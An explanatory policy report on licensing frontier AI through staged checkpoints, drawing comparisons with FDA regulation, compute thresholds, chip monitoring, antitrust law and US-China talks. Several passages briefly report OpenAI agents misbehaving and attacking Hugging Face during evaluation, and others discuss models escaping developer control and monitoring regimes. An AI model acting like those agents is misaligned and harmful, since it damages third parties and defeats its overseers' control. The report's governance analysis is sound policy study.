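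Generative AI devices may have too many possible inputs and outputs to test, according to MedTech Dive. The FDA therefore asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards, such as repeated benchmarks and doctors' reviews of sampled answers. Accelerated drug approval works similarly, and drug companies have often been late with the required follow-up studies. Software makers might be late less often, because they can monitor their products more cheaply than drug companies can run trials. The FDA would still need a quick way to act against those that fell behind.

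The FDA would still regulate the medical device rather than the general model underneath it. The model's developer could choose to give the FDA a confidential file that device makers could refer to in their applications. The law firm Morrison Foerster compares this to a gel capsule maker telling the FDA what is in its capsule without telling the drug company. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each device maker would still have to show that its product was safe and effective, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026).

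This division suits medicine, where every device has a stated purpose. It also means that no one in the process judges whether the underlying model could help someone attack a power station. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is a basis for discussion rather than a rule, and it leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. The comment period ended on 19 October.

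### Recall

How strict a checkpoint should be depends partly on how easily someone can undo a mistake. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off within hours, as Anthropic did when the government forced two of its models off the market in June. This stops new use immediately, but it doesn't recover stolen data or disable models distilled from the withdrawn one. Customers also lose a tool they may depend on, which could be dangerous if they include hospitals.

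Withdrawing a drug takes longer. Pharmacies and patients still have some of it, and doctors have to learn of the withdrawal and find another treatment. But the remaining stock eventually runs out or expires, and very few people could make more.

People who have downloaded a model's weights can keep using them even if the developer takes down the download page. A model therefore deserves a stricter check before its developer publishes the weights than before it goes on a server. One compromise is to offer the model through the company's own service for some months and publish the weights only if nothing serious happens. But users of the service use the model with its safeguards in place, so months without a serious incident would be little evidence of what people could do after removing those safeguards.

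### Four possible checkpoints

The table compares four places where a government could require permission.

| Checkpoint | What it could catch | What it would miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a large training run | Weak protection against theft, poorly isolated tests | Abilities and faults that appear only during training | The regulator may stop a harmless model |
| Before internal use | Unreliable agents, unsafe use in AI research | Accidents during training and testing | Slower research, many versions to review |
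| Before release | Misuse by customers, unsafe publication of weights | Harm inside the company, and later changes | Users wait for a better model |
| At each deployment | Harm in one use, such as bad medical advice | Dangerous abilities outside that use | A separate review for every application |

Before training, a regulator has no model to test, but it can inspect the company's security, the isolation of its tests and its plans for stopping if something goes wrong. Better isolation might well have prevented the Hugging Face attack. Companies reserve computing power far ahead, so they could apply for approval early and avoid leaving expensive chips idle. Refusing a training run because of what the model might become is much harder to justify, since the regulator would have little evidence beyond the model's size and the record of earlier models.

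A checkpoint before internal use would give the regulator an actual model to examine. The SAFE AI Act would create such a checkpoint, and the proposed waits would apply to research on later models, an important kind of internal use. But reviewing every version would require a large staff and delay work that carries little risk. OpenAI began training several research models in May and June alone. The regulator could review only models significantly more capable than any it has already examined. It would still need separate rules for testing, because the Hugging Face attack happened during the kind of evaluation that would come before this checkpoint.

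At release, the regulator can examine the model together with the safeguards customers will encounter, which gives better evidence about misuse than at any earlier point. Reviews of each deployment give the best evidence about benefits. For example, a hospital can measure whether an AI system helps its patients. But a small business that uses a chatbot to answer emails should not need a licence, so these reviews make sense only in fields where mistakes are serious, most of which already have a regulator.

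For the few models that could cause a disaster, the strongest case is for controls at several stages. The developer would have to meet security and containment conditions before training, pass a check of the model's abilities before wide internal use, and face the hardest test before publishing the weights. Monitoring during training would cover the period between the first two checks. OpenAI's agents were misbehaving weeks before the attack, and a duty to report this, like a drug company's duty to report serious side effects during a trial, might have brought it to the attention of someone who understood its importance. These controls would cost far more than a single review at release, so the law needs a way to identify the models that justify them.

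### The trouble with computing-power thresholds

The EU identifies them mainly by the amount of computation used in training, which a developer can estimate in advance. The threshold of 10²⁵ operations would very probably have covered the main model in the Hugging Face attack, since OpenAI describes that model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its public models.

Computation becomes a worse guide to danger as training methods improve. Suppose each year developers need only a third as much computation to reach the same ability. A model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take about 3.3 × 10²⁴ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁴ the year after, so the later versions would fall below a threshold of 10²⁵ even though they were equally dangerous. The regulator could keep lowering the threshold, but the rule would then cover more harmless models and small companies. Distilling a large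 model into a smaller one can also put a dangerous model below the threshold.

The threshold is based on the size of the training run, so it also does not count the computation that a model uses while it works. Agents that did an exceptionally large amount of reasoning were the main cause of the Hugging Face attack. The same weights can therefore be more or less dangerous depending on how long the developer lets them run on a task.

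California's SB 27 would use a developer's annual research spending instead of training compute. That would cover the largest companies even if their methods became more efficient, but not a small firm that fine-tunes a powerful open model. Both measures are better for deciding who must run tests than for deciding which models are dangerous. Test results can then determine which models need permission. Any threshold will still miss some dangerous models, so the AI Act lets the European Commission place a model under the stricter duties even if its training used fewer than 10²⁵ operations.

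## Can checkpoints for AI hold when companies and countries compete?

A government could probably enforce checkpoints on the few companies that train frontier models in its territory. It has much less power over developers abroad, and almost none over open models that people have already downloaded. The rules for drugs, data protection and gene editing work partly because other institutions, such as insurers and fertility clinics, help to enforce them, and AI has only some of that help.

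### Why the older rules are hard to evade

A company that sold an unapproved drug in the United States would have trouble finding anyone to pay for it. Insurers normally pay only for drugs that are on their own lists and prescribed by a licensed professional, so Carpenter and Ezell call the insurance market a de facto regulator. Patents help too, because a company must claim its molecule to protect it. Some people still get around the system by taking nutritional supplements as medicine or growing their own cannabis.

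GDPR binds foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU, and most would rather comply than lose that market. Embryo editing needs a clinic, a medical team and a willing patient, so authorities have several people to license or prosecute. Before 2025 it also had very few potential buyers.

In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg looks for patterns in past attempts to restrain technologies. Bans can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when one authority decides and enforces. Bans tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to monitor, have strong reasons to want it, or answer to many authorities. American limits on exporting encryption failed in the 1990s largely because code crossed borders easily. A 2006 US law on online gambling did better by stopping banks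 and card companies from processing the payments. It did not stop everyone, but no large American market developed.

Training a frontier model takes very visible infrastructure, but published weights are more like encryption code, and demand for AI is enormous. Sandberg also finds that research and commerce are easier to restrain than the technology itself, because researchers need funding and businesses fear lawsuits. This favours rules aimed at large AI companies, though Sandberg adds that none of the bans was completely effective.

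### The gain from moving first

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. To see why a company might race even if it would prefer that everyone waited, suppose two companies each decide whether to delay a model for safety tests. The table gives one company's profit, and the other faces the same choice.

| Company's choice | If its rival waits | If its rival releases at once |
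|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 4 |
| Release at once | 14 | 7 |

Each company earns more by releasing at once, whatever its rival does. Both therefore release and earn 7 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had waited. A fine of more than 4 would make waiting the better choice. If the regulator caught only half of the violations, the fine would have to exceed 8. Drug companies are also tempted to release early, but none of them can sell a new drug without approval, so a company that waits for the FDA does not lose its market position to a rival that skips review.

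The fine does not affect a rival in another country. Governments can bar foreign companies from serving customers in their countries, as Italy did with DeepSeek, but this works only on products. It does not stop a foreign developer from using a model for its own research or supplying it to its own armed forces, since neither requires customers abroad. Carpenter and Ezell consider common international rules far more important for AI than for medicine, because harm from a model can spread across borders.

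### Military value and open weights

Unlike a new blood pressure drug, frontier models could give an army an advantage, because they can find weaknesses in computer systems. A government that regulates them may therefore also want them for its own use and fear that a rival will get better ones.

States have sometimes given up weapons despite competition. Sandberg describes a 1995 protocol that banned blinding lasers before any army had used them in battle. Interest in these weapons appears low, but states have developed related ones that dazzle people or blind equipment. The ban on chemical weapons has a fairly effective inspection body, while the ban on biological weapons has no comparable enforcement and relies on a strong taboo. AI would be harder to inspect than chemical or biological weapons, because hospitals and armies can use the same model.

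A regulator that blocks a closed model because of a dangerous ability may only delay access to that ability. The best open-weight models are some months behind the leading closed ones, so an open model may offer the same ability within a year.

A delay can still be valuable if people use it to prepare. Sandberg mainly proposes changing the order in which technologies arrive, so that defences come before the dangers. Software companies could use a delay of several months to fix flaws a new model had found. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a policy research group, doubt that such a delay would help as much against engineered viruses, because protective equipment and other defences take longer to develop and distribute.

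### Following the chips

Supporters of AI controls reply that nobody can train a frontier model in secret. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, write that frontier training requires many thousands of advanced chips, though they accept that this could change. (This is Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, not Matthew Barnett, the critic of a long pause.) They want countries to build an "Off Switch", the means to monitor these chips and stop dangerous work, before anyone agrees to use it.

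If better methods cut the number of chips needed for the same ability to a third each year, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 1,200 after four years. Inspectors would find it much harder to notice 1,200 chips among the many that companies use for ordinary work. The newest models might still need enormous data centres, which inspectors could detect, but inspectors would gradually lose the ability to detect the training of models at any fixed level of danger.

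Finding a data centre also does not reveal what its owner is running. An inspector would need a way to tell a prohibited training run from a permitted one without copying the company's secrets. Fist and Khan recommend that the US government speed up development of this verification technology.

The United States already restricts chip sales to China, but mainly to stay ahead. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the most advanced China could buy with a licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That month the Commerce Department tightened the limits, including on overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent also said that China was ordering few H200s while it tried to build its own chip industry, which he thought was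 probably many years behind. If China succeeds, other countries will lose much of this control over its AI companies.

### How fast would a regulator have to be?

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and had released two successors by mid-November, about one every two and a half months. Fist and Khan cite a different measure of speed, the length of the software tasks that models can complete. That length, measured by the time a person would need, has doubled about every seven months. The table compares several regulatory periods with both trends, assuming the trends continue.

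| Period | Length | New Anthropic versions | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early government access under the June order | Up to 30 days | 0.4 | 1.1 times |
| Longest initial wait in Amodei's plan | 90 days | 1.2 | 1.3 times |
| FDA's standard review | 10 months | 4 | 2.7 times |
| Time before most SAFE AI Act rules apply | 18 months | 7 | 6 times |
| Average from a drug's first human trial to approval | 10.5 years | 50 | About 260,000 times |

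The last figure shows only that an approval process as long as a drug's would be useless for AI, because every model would be obsolete long before the regulator decided. The figure is not a forecast, and the comparison with drugs exaggerates the problem because AI tests are much faster than trials in patients.

A slow regulator would also have to handle many models at once. If five developers each finished a version every two and a half months, the regulator would receive two a month. With a ten-month review, it would be assessing 20 models at any time, compared with six for a 90-day review and two for a 30-day review. It could reduce that number by reviewing only versions significantly more capable than earlier ones.

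### Staff and money

In 2023 the FDA had about 18,000 staff and a budget of around $6.7 billion, nearly half of it from industry fees. These figures cover food, medical devices and tobacco as well as drugs. The AI testing bodies started far smaller. Britain put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. Congress provided up to $10 million in 2024 for the American body, now called CAISI.

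One bill would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI. That is a large increase, but it would not pay for many people if the agency had to compete for staff. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) reports seeing Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. At that rate, $100 million would pay for 250 people and leave nothing for computing power. An AI regulator would have far fewer products to examine than the FDA, though, so a small staff of experts might be enough.

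Fees from developers could pay for more. But if five developers each paid a tenth of a $100 million budget, officials might hesitate to offend any of them. Congress could reduce this danger by setting the fees in law and giving the agency a fixed budget, so that it would not lose money if it refused a model or a developer left the market.

### Would licensing protect the leading companies?

Established companies have often asked for rules that hurt their competitors. According to Sandberg, Canada banned margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely because the dairy industry lobbied for it. Critics of AI licensing fear that it would also hurt competitors, since a large developer can easily afford lawyers and evaluators that a new company cannot. Websites dropped small suppliers after GDPR took effect, which gives this fear some support.

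A high threshold answers part of this charge. California's SB 27 would cost a new company nothing until it spent more than $1 billion a year on frontier AI research, though the threshold would not help a company about to reach it. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval regulation may depend on having few companies, because a regulator can watch a handful of large developers much more easily than hundreds of small ones. A government might therefore have to choose between strict control and many competitors.

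The placement of a checkpoint also affects how concentrated power becomes. Fist and Khan worry that if AI progress speeds up, even a few weeks of private use could give a company models far better than anyone else's. The company might then gain great economic power or a large advantage in hacking. A checkpoint only at release could make this worse, because the company could keep using its model internally while the public waited. A checkpoint before internal use would delay the company too.

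Karpf objects to letting companies set the pace at all. He was responding to Amodei's September essay, which asked AI companies to let in outside evaluators, proposed common rules for developers in democratic countries and called for coordination with China. Karpf thinks that Amodei's concern is genuine but that his proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was preparing to go public. He also thinks Amodei could revise any proposal that got in the company's way.

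The evaluators are Karpf's main example. Amodei compares them to the supervisors inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks admit supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He expects evaluators who earn a fifth of what their neighbours earn to eventually apply for jobs at the company. If the AI industry paid them as much as its own staff, they would depend on its money. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed.

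Amodei's November plan would partly answer this objection by giving evaluators a legal role and letting the government block a model, but the problem of pay would remain. A law could bar evaluators from working for a company for some years after examining it, though this would also make the job less attractive. Karpf also suggests, following Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), that the commission enforce existing law more aggressively. That would avoid rules written by the industry, but the commission would mostly act after a product had done harm.

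### The antitrust suit

Companies that try to slow down together may also break competition law. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent other paying subscribers across the country, and they argue that the companies agreed to slow AI development and that this would make the subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

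The complaint alleges that most of the coordination happened on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with it. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs built their case from such public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, while Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one.

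The companies have a plausible defence, because praising a rival's essay is not obviously the same as making a deal with that rival. The plaintiffs also accept that each company may slow down on its own. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they object to private agreements that replace competition, but not to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

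FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of AI companies that ask for safety rules while seeking an antitrust exemption to agree on limits, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and propose their own structure for safety talks.

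Much safety work may also not need an antitrust exemption. The lawyer Evan Miller thinks companies can already cooperate in several ways, with different degrees of legal protection (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) considers whether existing law already covers such cooperation or regulators need to give clearer guidance. Sharing a method for testing models is much easier to defend under antitrust law than agreeing on when to release them.

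Drug companies never had to agree on a common pace, because the law required the same trials of all of them. The biologists who paused their experiments in 1974 did agree among themselves, but they were not selling competing products. A compulsory checkpoint would spare AI companies the legal risk of agreeing on a pace themselves, which is a strong argument for putting any slowdown into law.

### What the United States and China have agreed

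The US and China have agreed to talk about AI risks and to warn each other of incidents, but they have not agreed to limit AI development. After a summit in Washington in September, they announced a channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue planned for November, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026). The Chinese statement on the summit gave few details. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that officials planned to share testing methods and alert each other directly to serious incidents.

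Even a simple alert channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. OpenAI took four days to trace the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents. If such agents attacked a Chinese company or ministry, Beijing might suspect the US government. A quick warning could help calm the situation, though the channel would not prevent the attack itself.

When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that both leaders had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Neither side has explained how this will work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The understanding covers one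 use of AI and leaves both countries free to build more capable models.

Competition continues alongside the talks. Bessent called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and analysts told CNA in *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) that the new chip limits could strain relations. Fist and Khan want the United States to extend its lead while keeping cooperation possible. A larger lead would give American companies more time to slow down safely, but the measures that extend it could make China less willing to cooperate. The two leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

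Barnett and Scher also consider a world in which countries hold each other back by threatening to sabotage rival AI projects. This arrangement would need no treaty, but it could escalate into open conflict. It would work only while countries could see what their rivals were building, so, like inspections, it depends on data centres being large and visible.

### Restraint without a treaty

Embryo editing is the best precedent for people who think countries could restrain AI without a formal agreement. Dozens of governments separately decided against using edited embryos to produce children, and no country permits it. He Jiankui did it anyway, but his experiment did not start a race to do the same.

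Governments that banned embryo editing gave up very little. A country with a ban loses no military strength and few sales if its neighbour allows the practice, and most families at risk of a genetic disease can use embryo testing instead. Sandberg similarly attributes the success of bans on human cloning to very low demand. A country that stopped training frontier models could lose both income and military strength, so it has a much stronger reason to consider what other countries are doing.

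The precedent is more useful for dangers that would harm the developer's own country first. If a model escaped its developer's control, the damage might begin at home, so a government would have reason to require better containment even if its rivals did not. Rival countries could also refuse to let AI start a major military operation by itself, because neither side would want to end up in a war that an AI started. Limiting what models can do would require more trust, since a country that secretly broke the limit could gain a large advantage. Governments would therefore need to monitor each other's chips and data centres, which nobody has had to do for embryo editing.
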